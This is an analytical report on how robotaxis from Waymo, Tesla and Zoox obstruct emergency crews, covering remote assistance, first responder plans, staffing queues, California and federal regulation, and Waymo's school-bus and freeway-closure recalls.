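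## What can remote staff and crews on the scene do when the car gets it wrong?

If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and does not leave by itself, a person has to get it moving. That could be one of the operator's remote assistants, a member of the crew, or a technician the operator sends to the scene.

### What remote assistants can do

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how they use remote assistants. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its assistants only give advice. Waymo and Zoox described similar arrangements for their robotaxis.

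According to Waymo's letter, a car requests help when a situation is ambiguous, even if it could continue on its own. The request goes to an available assistant who has passed a test for that type. The assistant might check whether anyone is in the car or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car can reject the advice, and it usually resolves the situation itself before anyone answers.

Waymo's remote assistants do not watch the cars between requests. If a car stops in front of an ambulance and its software treats stopping as the correct response, the car may never request help. The crew then has to contact the company. Waymo's Event Response Team, a senior group based in the United States, deals with police and fire crews.

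Waymo's staff cannot drive a car remotely in the ordinary sense. They have a tool that can move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 they had used it only in training. According to Tesla's letter, its staff can move a car a short way forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this avoids waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach the car.

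Remote driving could be very useful on a blocked street, where the car may need to move only a few metres. But the remote driver sees the street slightly late. At 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay, and firefighters may be standing close to it.

### From the first request to a clear street

Operators do not seem to have published a timed record of any one blockage from start to finish, so the table below draws on several incidents. The typical times come from Waymo's letter, the Austin time from The Texas Tribune, and the power cut times from SFMTA.

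| Step | Documented time | Where |
|---|---|---|
| The car's question reaches a remote assistant | About 0.15 seconds to the United States, 0.25 to the Philippines | Waymo, typical |
| The assistant answers | "A matter of seconds" on average | Waymo, typical |
| The crew reaches a person at the company | Up to 3 minutes | Officials' complaints, March 2026 |
| The same step with an overloaded hotline | Up to 53 minutes on one call | San Francisco power cut |
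| An assistant tries to free the car before checking the officer's identity | More than 30 seconds | Dallas explosion |
| An officer drives the car away | Within 90 seconds of arriving | Austin shooting |
| A company technician comes for the car | Not there 27 minutes after the first call | San Francisco power cut |

The electronic delay is trivial, and almost all the time goes on finding a person, explaining the problem and getting permission. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) treats the Austin case as a sign of the limits of remote supervision, because a local officer had to move the car. The case also shows that manual control can work quickly when an officer is nearby and knows what to do.

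Reaching the company is not always enough. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of San Francisco's fire department, told city supervisors in March 2026 that remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled car, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

### Three sets of instructions

Operators publish first responder interaction plans, which tell crews how to identify, contact, stop and move the operators' vehicles. The next table compares Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025), Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) for its Jaguar cars, and Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025).

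| | Tesla | Waymo | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise it | Model Y with "Robotaxi" in gold letters | White Jaguar with sensors on the roof | Identical front and rear, no steering wheel |
| Contact staff | Phone, or the car's speaker and touchscreen | Phone, a QR code on the side windows, or buttons on the steering wheel | Phone, or the speakers on the doors |
| Keep it still | Ask staff, surround the car, chock the wheels, open a door | Open a door and keep it open | Ask staff, who alone can switch off self-driving |
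| Move it | Ask staff to move it, or show a badge to the car's camera and drive it | Ask staff to authorise manual mode, then drive it | Let it move under its own power, or tow it |
| Last resort | Lift or tow it | Use any suitable means, with likely sensor damage | Push it with another vehicle's push bumper, with possible sensor damage |

Much of this advice is about keeping the car still, which protects a crew at a crash but doesn't help when the car is blocking an ambulance and has to move. A Waymo will not drive itself while a door is open. Opening a Tesla's door switches off self-driving, and a Tesla employee has to review the incident before switching it on again. A firefighter who opens the door to look for a driver may therefore stop the car from driving itself away.

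Sirens pose a similar difficulty. Tesla and Waymo both design their cars to pull over and stay put when a police car is behind them with its lights flashing. An ambulance stuck behind a robotaxi could look much the same. A car that confused the two would pull over, which might be enough, but it would then wait for someone to release it even if the crew needed the space it was in. Both companies also have instructions for letting emergency vehicles pass, but their plans don't explain how the cars distinguish a traffic stop from an ambulance that needs to get by.

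Crews also have to remember each company's signals, because a firefighter who has learned one company's could easily misread another's. On a Tesla, hazard lights flashing at double speed mean that self-driving is off. On a Waymo, flashing hazard lights may mean only that the car has been stopped for a while. A Zoox has green lights on its ends when self-driving is on.

Zoox's vehicle is the hardest to deal with because an officer can't get in and drive it. If it cannot move under its own power, a tow truck has to winch the 2,650 kg vehicle aboard. Zoox's technicians cannot release the parking brake at the scene, so the crew must put skates under all four wheels. Loading it this way would probably take far longer than the 90 seconds in Austin. But a Zoox can travel in either direction without turning around, so it could back out of a closed street without the kind of turn that left a Waymo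 across Nueces Street.

### What training and outside assessments cover

Waymo had trained 2,500 first responders by August 2023, 15,000 by December 2024 and 25,000 by December 2025. It now says it has trained more than 35,000 at over 150 agencies. Waymo and GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices, have also produced an online course for police, fire, ambulance and tow crews.

These figures count the people who attended training, but they don't show whether those people can clear a street faster. Training probably does help. After the Austin shooting, Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs the transport safety group Farm & City, told the Tribune that four years earlier there had been no system for an officer to move such a car. But a course cannot shorten the time a crew spends on hold, and an officer may not encounter a stalled robotaxi until long after the training.

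TÜV SÜD assessed Waymo's first responder program in 2024 using a guideline from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. According to Waymo, TÜV SÜD took part in tests on a closed course and confirmed that the cars could recognise officers' instructions and handle active accident scenes. In its announcement, Waymo does not give the number of tests or mention any review of real emergencies, hotline wait times or its capacity to handle a surge in calls.

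Waymo's head of safety best practices said in the same announcement that the company had spent years "informing industry best practices". The assessment is therefore good evidence that Waymo's program met a standard written by its own industry, but much weaker evidence that the program works at a fire.

TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance separately in 2025. According to Waymo (2025), which announced the result in November, the auditors reviewed training and working practices, spent several days at a Waymo site and found that the company followed the consortium's guidance. The power cut overwhelmed Waymo's remote assistants the following month, so the audit either did not test for a surge of that size or did not test for it rigorously enough.

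### Why waits grow so suddenly

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide, including the Event Response Team, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one for every 43 cars, which can be enough on a normal day because few cars need help at once. Waymo does not publish how many requests its assistants receive or how long they spend on each, so the inputs below are assumed.

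Suppose that 20 assistants can answer questions about dark traffic lights and that each answer takes a minute on average. Together they can handle 20 questions a minute. If questions arrive at random and some take longer than others, the average wait in minutes is

W = C / (20 − r)

Here r is the number of questions per minute, which must be below 20. C, the chance that every assistant is busy when a question arrives, comes from the Erlang C formula, which engineers developed for telephone systems.

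| Questions per minute | Chance that all 20 are busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4% | Almost none |
| 16 | 26% | 4 seconds |
| 19 | 76% | 45 seconds |
| 30 | Practically 100% | 15 minutes after half an hour, and rising |

The formula does not apply to the last row, where ten more questions arrive each minute than the assistants can answer. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new question takes 15 minutes to reach the front. If all 829 Waymos in the area of the power cut had asked at once, the last would have waited about 40 minutes.

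In practice, the queue cannot be longer than the number of cars, because a waiting car does not send a second request. But after a car receives a response, it may soon reach another dark traffic light and rejoin the queue.

Waits rise so steeply near full capacity that a modest change can shorten them considerably. Halving the questions from 30 to 15 a minute would cut the average wait to about two seconds. Doubling the staff would also work, but the extra people would have to be ready when the lights went out. Zoox says in its letter that it reduces how many robotaxis are available when its assistants are stretched. This should help when demand builds slowly, but less when hundreds of cars are already on the street.

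If assistants answer requests in the order they arrive, a car blocking a fire engine can wait behind hundreds that aren't blocking anyone. Smith warned that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays escalate beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Waymo has since told San Francisco's supervisors that it has created a form of triage, according to SFCTA.

An overload can also prevent crews from moving the cars themselves. Tesla and Waymo both require an employee to authorise manual control, so an officer beside the car may have to wait on the same overloaded hotline. Waymo's guide does let crews move a car by other means if they can't reach the company.

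### What Markey's inquiry found

The queue calculation needs assumed inputs partly because all seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their remote assistants help, which is the main finding of his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo called such data a trade secret and argued, fairly, that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, since the cars resolve most questions themselves. But a city planning for an earthquake needs to know how many requests reach a person and how many the company can handle at once.

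The inquiry also found that Waymo was the only one of the seven to use assistants overseas. About half of its assistants are in the Philippines, and they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replied that it trains them on local road rules and keeps the most complex emergency work in the United States.

Average one-way communication delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds across the companies that gave figures. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. Minutes on hold would delay a blocked ambulance far more than the extra tenth of a second needed to reach remote staff in the Philippines.

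Every company said its cars would ignore dangerous instructions from a remote assistant. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, found that a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. San Francisco's firefighters, meanwhile, complain that remote staff sometimes cannot get a car to move. Letting assistants overrule the car more often would free some blocked crews, but it would also make the assistants' mistakes more dangerous.

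Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced that he was working on legislation covering remote assistants' location, qualifications and communication delays (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, he accepted that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup (Markey, 2026).

### Who should do the work?

Smith argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" the development and operation of driverless cars. KQED reported that Carroll, San Francisco's emergency management director, complained at the March hearing that crews were becoming "default roadside assistance".

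TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* describes a case in Redwood City, California. The highway patrol had turned traffic around, but a Waymo employee said the company's car could not turn around. The employee wanted officers to drive it away and arrange transport for the passenger, although Waymo has a roadside team for such work.

Waymo says first responders asked for a way to move its cars. The company does not "seek to make it the default" and tries to limit how often crews do this, according to a statement reported by Futurism. At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo's representatives agreed with officials that the company relied too much on crews to remove disabled cars. They still disagree mostly about how quickly Waymo must reduce that reliance. The company would not tell the supervisors how many staff it had added for surges.

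Crews moved only a few of the cars stranded in the power cut, and Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved the rest. That small number understates the burden on crews, because they tend to step in when the road is needed immediately. They also lose time to calls and training.

An officer standing beside a car can nearly always move it sooner than a technician who has to cross the city, so crews should keep the ability to take over, and it is worth training them to do so. The public need not pay for this, because operators could reimburse cities for each rescue and for the hours crews spend in training. That would also give operators a reason to reduce the number of rescues needed.

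## What do regulators now require?

NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, wrote to developers of driverless cars on 8 July 2026 about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, listed cases of cars driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", the engineering term for a system that falls short although nothing in it has broken. A company therefore can't defend itself by showing that every part worked as designed. Morrison also denied that emergency scenes are "edge cases", the industry's term for situations so unusual that a developer might be excused for not planning for them. Waymo had called the San Francisco power cut a "novel challenge", but NHTSA now seems less likely to accept that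 argument.

Morrison asked developers to focus on the problem immediately and to present their solutions at meetings that NHTSA would schedule by the end of July. Morrison added that the agency would use its enforcement powers against developers that left significant safety concerns unaddressed. But the letter is not a binding rule, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out. It names no company, though Axios' *Future of Mobility* said the target was clearly Waymo. It also sets no performance standard, such as how quickly a car must clear a street or how often it may fail.

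A week later, Morrison still planned to meet developers in the coming weeks, according to Transport Topics (2026). Neither NHTSA nor the companies seem to have published an account of the meetings, so outsiders cannot tell what solutions the companies offered or whether the agency found them adequate.

Federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, so that different testers would reach the same verdict on the same car. An instruction to "get out of the way" is too vague to meet that requirement. To turn the letter into a rule, NHTSA would have to specify details such as the width of the street, the ambulance's speed, the volume of its siren and the number of seconds the car has to move.

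NHTSA has started work on standards for automated driving that could meet this requirement, according to its *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*. The newsletter *Mid-Summer News* reports that the agency wants driving tests based on "behavioral competencies" by 2028. On 30 July, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE International to develop performance standards, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, said the consortium should not replace binding federal rules. In late July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill that would require NHTSA to set minimum standards for how driverless cars deal with first responders, but for now the measurable duties come from the states.

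### California's time limits

California's legislature passed Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024, adding section 38751 to the Vehicle Code (FindLaw, 2025). The section took effect on 1 July 2026. Operators must run a free phone line for emergency officials and answer every call within 30 seconds. Each car also needs a two-way voice link through which a crew can reach someone within 30 seconds. Whoever answers the phone line or voice link must know what the cars are doing, so a recorded greeting or a receptionist would not count.

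The person who answers must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. The word "or" leaves some doubt about whether staff must be able to do all three. If immobilising the car is enough, a company could comply and still leave the car in front of an ambulance.

Emergency officials can also create an "avoidance area" by sending a company a message that closes the area to its cars. They can identify the area by address, intersection or coordinates, and must say how long the closure will last. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

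If a car has a manual override, the company must give police and firefighters access to it and train them to use it. This provision does not mention ambulance crews, so a paramedic who isn't a firefighter may have to call the company or find a police officer, even when the car is blocking the ambulance.

The 30-second limit is easy to check from phone records but hard to meet during a crisis. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier example of remote assistants (20 people and an average of a minute per call), the chance that a caller waits longer than t minutes is

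P = C e^(−(20 − r)t)

Here r is the number of calls per minute and C is again the chance that all 20 people are busy. At ten calls a minute, about one caller in 40,000 waits longer than 30 seconds. At 16 calls a minute, 3.5% do, although the average wait is only four seconds. At 19 calls a minute, 46% do. A company could therefore report a short average wait and still miss the limit on dozens of every 1,000 calls. The section has no exception for a small share of late answers, so a company has to staff the line for its busiest hour, which is probably also when crews most need an answer.

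Companies must certify that they comply before the DMV can renew or expand their permits. This gives them a strong reason to comply, but it also means each company is the first to assess whether its own phone line meets the requirements.

### The DMV's April rules

On 28 April 2026 the California DMV finished a broad revision of its rules for driverless cars. Its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), describes the same time limits and new ways to enforce them. The department can now limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. In 2023, when it wanted Cruise to run fewer cars, it had to negotiate the reduction. In November 2026 the state barred Waymo from freeways but let it continue on city streets.

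Police can also send a company a notice of noncompliance when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. In 2022, San Francisco police could not cite Cruise because there was no driver to sign the ticket. An officer can now leave the notice in the car or mail it to the company, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the rules. The notice is weaker than a ticket. The DMV presents it as a way to improve "visibility and accountability" and does not mention a fine. It may be most useful as evidence, because repeated notices about blocked ambulances would help the DMV justify restricting a fleet.

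The DMV dropped several proposals, including one that would have required companies to certify their cars' ability to recognise various kinds of emergency vehicle. Commenters replied that a car should respond to an emergency vehicle as the Vehicle Code requires, without having to identify every agency's version of one, and the DMV agreed. Companies now certify that their cars are designed to detect and respond to active emergency vehicles and first responders in line with the code.

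This is an improvement, because a car can recognise every model of ambulance and still stop in front of one. But companies certify the car's design rather than its performance. The DMV also named only three sections of the code, which cover yielding to a siren, passing a stopped emergency vehicle and following one too closely. It left out the sections on fire hoses and obeying an officer, although crews in San Francisco and Austin have complained about both.

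It also dropped a requirement that companies state how many people retrieve their stopped cars and how quickly those people respond. Companies had objected that these details change too often.

The DMV also deleted an earlier draft's requirement for an exterior indicator showing whether self-driving was on and whether the car was going to stay stopped. This would have helped an emergency crew decide whether to wait for the car or go around it. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, was disappointed by the deletion. The DMV replied that vehicle equipment and design are NHTSA's responsibility, and the final rules require only an indicator inside the cabin.

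### "Leave" and "direct to leave"

The California DMV also narrowed its definition of an avoidance area. It first proposed to prohibit driverless cars from operating in such an area until the agency that closed it reopened it. The DMV's *Express Terms*, a draft from January 2026, instead defines it as an area that a company "must issue direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid for a stated time.

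The department explains in its statement of reasons that commenters thought the original wording went beyond Assembly Bill 1777, which requires only a direction. San Francisco's SFMTA had objected to a different part of the wording because it would have required busy dispatchers and crews to reopen every area themselves, whereas under the statute a closure expires automatically.

Under the original wording, a car still driving inside a closed area would have broken the rule, however quickly its company had acted. The final wording lets a company meet its duty by sending the direction after 90 seconds, even if a car stays for half an hour. In its announcement, the DMV is stricter than in its definition, warning that any car already inside "must exit" and that a violation may lead to restrictions or suspension. A company facing a penalty would probably rely on the definition.

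There is a good case for the narrower duty. A company controls when it sends an instruction, but a car may be boxed in by traffic, or its only way out may lead past the fire. A strict deadline for leaving could encourage risky driving around people on foot. But the instruction helps a crew only if the cars act on it. The state could keep the two-minute limit and also require companies to report how long each car took to leave. These reports would settle disputes like the one between Austin and Waymo over the mass shooting.

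### How Senate Bill 1246 changed

Even after Assembly Bill 1777, companies did not have to send anyone to a car that was blocking a street, according to *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026). Conklin lobbies for an association of California cities. State Senator Dave Cortese's Senate Bill 1246 will require companies to send someone. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028.

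Legislators weakened the bill considerably before passing it. The table compares the version the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in April with the final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026).

| | April bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a technician | At the scene within 10 minutes | Sent immediately, with the DMV to set guidelines on reasonable arrival times |
| Blocking a traffic lane | Move the car within 5 minutes if it can drive, or 30 if it needs a technician or a tow | No fixed limit |
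| Interfering with an emergency | Banned, with a $10,000 fine per car | Fine of up to $10,000 per car, but only after 30 minutes from a request for a technician |
| Number of remote staff | At least one for every three robotaxis | Enough to respond immediately to every call |
| Who must be in the United States | Remote assistants, remote drivers and technicians | Remote drivers |
| Cars without driving controls | Must have an emergency steering wheel | Remote staff must be able to put the car in neutral, move it as directed or turn it off |
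| Three or more violations | Grounds for losing a permit or shrinking the fleet | No such rule |

In May, legislators raised the ten-minute arrival limit to 20 minutes, which companies would have had to meet 90% of the time, and reduced the staffing ratio to one person for every five cars, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the amendments. By July, they had left arrival times to the DMV, according to a later California State Assembly analysis.

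A percentage target can hide the worst failures. If officials asked for a technician 100 times in a quarter, a company could be late ten times and still comply, even if all ten delays happened on the night of a power cut. The final law avoids this problem but leaves companies without a numerical standard until the DMV writes its guidelines, which are due by the day the law takes effect.

The fine for obstructing an emergency applies much less often than one might expect from the headline figure. The 30 minutes start when an official asks for a technician, not when the car stops, so a crew that first spends 20 minutes trying to get the car moved remotely has to wait another 30 before the fine can apply. The fine doesn't apply if an officer drives the car away before then.

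The next table shows how both versions would have applied to past California incidents. In one, a Waymo got stuck near a grass fire by Redwood City in August 2025. A highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office.

| Incident | Length | April bill's fine for interference | Final law's fine for obstruction |
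|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise car in front of a fire engine, April 2022 | Less than 25 seconds | $10,000 | None |
| Waymo outside the Powell Street fire station, June 2023 | More than 8 minutes | $10,000 | None |
| Waymo near the Redwood City grass fire, August 2025 | About 30 minutes | $10,000 | Depends on when officers asked for a technician |
| Waymo that stopped an ambulance during the power cut, December 2025 | At least 27 minutes after the city's first call | $10,000 | Up to $10,000 if the call counted as a request and the car stayed another 3 minutes |

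The fine in the final law would miss most of the blockages that crews have complained about. Thirty minutes is far too long for a patient in cardiac arrest. The April version had the opposite fault, since it could have fined a company as much for a 25-second blockage as for an hour-long one. The final law mainly governs how quickly companies retrieve their cars, and it contains no general ban on obstructing emergency crews.

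A separate fine of up to $5,000 can apply sooner. Companies owe it if they fail to send a technician at once after learning that a car is stuck and blocking traffic or emergency access, or if they don't warn local officials about a fleet-wide failure. The judge must consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted and whether it was repeated, and may also consider causes beyond the company's control.

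Other parts of the law address what went wrong in the San Francisco power cut. In a fleet-wide failure, a company must immediately tell dispatchers where its affected cars are and what state they are in. It must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions it may need at once. The company works out that number itself, which would be a serious weakness if the law did not also require enough staff to respond to every call immediately. The only exception is a wider telecommunications failure outside the company's control.

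Companies will also have to acknowledge an avoidance-area message within two minutes, which will give both sides a record of when it arrived. They must send the DMV their technicians' response times and records of obstructions every quarter, and the DMV must publish summary statistics for each company. These statistics could matter more than the fines, because operators have so far refused to publish most such figures.

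The law will also let city attorneys and county counsel sue, and the city or county will keep the penalties. In 2022 and 2023, San Francisco could only complain to the state.

### Other places, other approaches

San Francisco may act before 2028. Connie Chan, a member of its Board of Supervisors, proposed charging companies when a driverless car impedes an emergency response or causes a false emergency report. The city attorney was drafting the measure in July 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). Chan described the charge as a "cost recovery fee", although the headline calls it a fine. A fee based on a crew's lost time could apply to a three-minute blockage that the state's obstruction fine doesn't cover, though the amount would probably be small.

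Mariano Elias of the fire department told ABC7 that his officers had written 31 internal reports on driverless cars. In some incidents, a Waymo came nose to nose with a fire engine, detected the siren and stopped. If those accounts are right, the car may have done nearly what the statute requires, and the city will have to define "impedes" carefully to cover such stops.

New Texas regulations will also require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Licensing lets the state revoke a company's permission to operate. An emergency response plan guarantees little by itself, since Waymo already had one for first responders when San Francisco's dispatchers were stuck on hold.

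Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general standard. It aims for authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and also requires an acceptably low risk of traffic offences. Much of Britain's guidance on making way for ambulances is only advice, so many blockages would not count as offences. The regulator could still address them through the comparison with a competent driver, if it counts a delayed ambulance as a safety issue.

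The European Union must approve a type of automated vehicle before companies can put it into service, and the vehicle's driving system must follow the traffic rules of the country where it operates. The United Nations' regulation on automated lane keeping, a much narrower kind of system, contains a similar duty. In Germany, such a duty would include forming a corridor for emergency vehicles on the motorway. On a narrow city street, the duty would have the same gaps as the local traffic law.

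| Place | Status | What officials can time or count | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NHTSA's letter of July 2026, not binding | Nothing yet | Whether a car interacts safely with first responders |
| California now | Time limits in force since July 2026 | A 30-second answer and a two-minute direction to the fleet | Whether the car gave way properly |
| California from July 2028 | Senate Bill 1246, signed | Two minutes to acknowledge a closure, 30 minutes before the largest fine | What arrival time is reasonable |
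| San Francisco | Fee in draft in July 2026 | Possibly the crew's lost time | What counts as impeding a response |
| Texas | New rules in 2026 | Whether the company has a licence and a plan | Whether the plan works |
| Britain | Act passed in 2024, taking effect in stages | The rate of traffic offences | What a careful and competent driver would do |
| European Union | Approval rules in force | Breaches of clear traffic rules | How to apply vague ones |
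| United Nations | Regulation for automated lane keeping | Breaches of clear traffic rules | How to apply vague ones |

### Precise limits or general standards?

California's precise limits apply mostly to a company's staff, whose response times are easy to record. An overloaded hotline would violate the 30-second rule, and a company that took half an hour to close an area would violate the two-minute rule. Neither rule covers much of what went wrong in Dallas, where a remote assistant was already on the line but a deputy still had to drive the car out of the street.

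A general standard can cover driving that no legislator foresaw. San Francisco argued that any human driver in the Cruise car's position in April 2022 would have reversed out of the fire engine's way. That argument would be strong under a competent-driver standard, even though Cruise could say its car had pulled over and stopped as the statute requires. But someone has to decide each case, and the company and the crew usually give different accounts. The company may not learn until afterwards how much delay was too much.

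Companies that opposed Senate Bill 1246 said its limits were fixed regardless of distance and traffic. They told the Senate committee that no technician could reach every part of California in ten minutes, and gave the example of exits 50 and 78 on Interstate 40, which they said were more than 60 miles apart. The distance is probably about 28 miles, because California numbers its exits by the mile, but that is still too far to drive in ten minutes.

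They also noted that the average commute in Los Angeles takes nearly 32 minutes. This is a weaker argument, because a company can station technicians around the city, as ambulance services do with their crews, although technicians can't use sirens to get through traffic. A ten-minute limit might be achievable in central San Francisco, but it was a poor rule for the whole state. Legislators responded sensibly by telling the DMV to consider location, traffic, fleet size and the type of emergency.

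In *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, correctly objected that the staffing ratio had no connection to how often cars request help. For Waymo's 3,000 cars, a ratio of one assistant to three cars would require 1,000 assistants on duty instead of about 70, and one to five would require 600. Most would have little to do on a normal day. A limit on how long crews wait is a better measure, because a company can meet it by hiring more people or by making cars that need less help.

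Opponents also warned that city penalties would create a patchwork of local enforcement. The final law reduces this risk because every city must apply the same state duties and persuade a court before collecting a fine. Separate city fees could bring the problem back, especially if each city defined a blockage differently, which would strengthen companies' case against local enforcement.

The best rules would probably set precise limits for phone lines, closures and technicians, and a general duty for driving. California's rules are close to this, but their largest fine starts too late. The state could fine companies for each minute that a car blocks a crew, starting soon after the crew first signals to it. A company would then pay little for a 30-second delay but a lot for a 20-minute one, so it would save money by clearing the way sooner.

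### Could federal law override the states?

Under the US Constitution, federal law prevails over conflicting state law. According to the Senate committee, this can happen when Congress says so directly, when Congress takes over a whole field of regulation, or when a state rule makes federal law impossible to obey or obstructs its purpose.

The SELF DRIVE Act was introduced in the House of Representatives in February 2026. The version before the committee in April would have overridden all state and local laws on automated vehicles. It would also have allowed some cars to have no manual controls, while the April version of California's Senate Bill 1246 required every commercial driverless car to have an emergency steering wheel. California's legislators later dropped that requirement, which removed the clearest conflict between the two bills.

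The House left the act out of its main transport bill in the spring, and the Eno Center for Transportation thought it unlikely to pass in the current session. The threat of preemption has still influenced California. The DMV dropped the outside indicator partly because it considered vehicle design NHTSA's responsibility. In July, NHTSA allowed Zoox to deploy 2,500 of its vehicles, which have no steering wheel, so a state that required a steering wheel would now be more likely to be sued.

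NHTSA may be able to displace some state rules without a new act of Congress. Under federal law, once a national safety standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state generally cannot keep a different standard for it. If the tests planned for 2028 include responding to a siren, they could displace California's certification for detecting emergency vehicles. California's rules on phone lines, technicians and response records would be easier to defend, because they govern how a company runs its service rather than how it builds its cars.

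## What have companies changed in their cars, and did the changes work?

After a robotaxi makes a mistake, its operator can change how the cars drive, restrict where they go, or improve the help they get from people. Nearly all the changes on public record since December 2025 are Waymo's. The most detailed accounts are in its recall filings, because a company has to tell NHTSA what was wrong and what it did about it. Waymo has most often responded by restricting where its cars go. It has also changed how they drive, but in the two cases with a long enough record to judge, similar incidents happened again.

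### School buses

Texas drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. This duty is much more precise than the duty to clear a path for an ambulance, and a camera can easily record a violation. If software fixes work for any duty to other vehicles, they should work for this one.

In autumn 2025, Waymos began stopping for school buses and then setting off again too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed by Waymo, explains why. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

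A feature meant to make the cars give way made them move when they were required to stay still. A company that makes its cars quicker to move for ambulances could cause a similar fault unless it also tests situations where they must not move.

Waymo's engineers noticed that its cars were passing stopped school buses more often, and in October they found the cause. The first known case was on 22 September. Between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule, Waymo installed a fix that made staying stopped for a bus take priority over getting out of the way. All 3,067 cars had the new software by the time Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

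In a November letter, Austin's school district listed 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing its buses, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. One car drove on while a student was still in the road. The district wrote that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended", as Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reported. Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend its service in school districts. Waymo refused because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

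The district seems to have been closer to the truth. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymos to determine whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. Most of the school bus incidents the agency had counted happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

The fix may still have helped, even though most of the incidents came after it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were 20 incidents in the ten school weeks before the fix and 25 in the 25 school weeks after it. More than half would have happened after the fix, but the weekly rate would have halved. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, reports that NHTSA marked the totals as confidential, so outsiders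 can't do this calculation with the real figures.

Some of the later incidents may also have had other causes. In one case, a Waymo passed a school bus because a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. Changing the car's priorities could not have prevented that incident.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. The lack of citations is weaker evidence than a count of violations would be, because a citation requires someone to record the violation and schools close for the summer. But if the cars no longer pass stopped school buses, the changes made after the unsuccessful November 2025 fix probably worked.

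### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. The following spring, its cars started driving into closed work zones. The table lists the events of 2026 in order. The entries up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the amended filing for Waymo's first freeway recall. The later entries come from press reports.

| Date | What happened |
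|---|---|
| 11 April | A Waymo in Phoenix drives past ramp closure signs into a planned work zone |
| 19 April | Five more do the same |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the cases and limits freeway driving until it has measures in place to improve how its cars respond to closures |
| 18 May | Seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
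| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall, covering 3,871 cars |
| 16 June | It starts installing new software |
| 25 June | Its cars begin returning to freeways |
| 29 June | The last car gets the software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymos from its freeways |
| 17 November | The ban becomes public, and Waymo confirms that it has paused freeway rides in its other markets |
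| 19 November | Waymo files another freeway recall, without a finished remedy |

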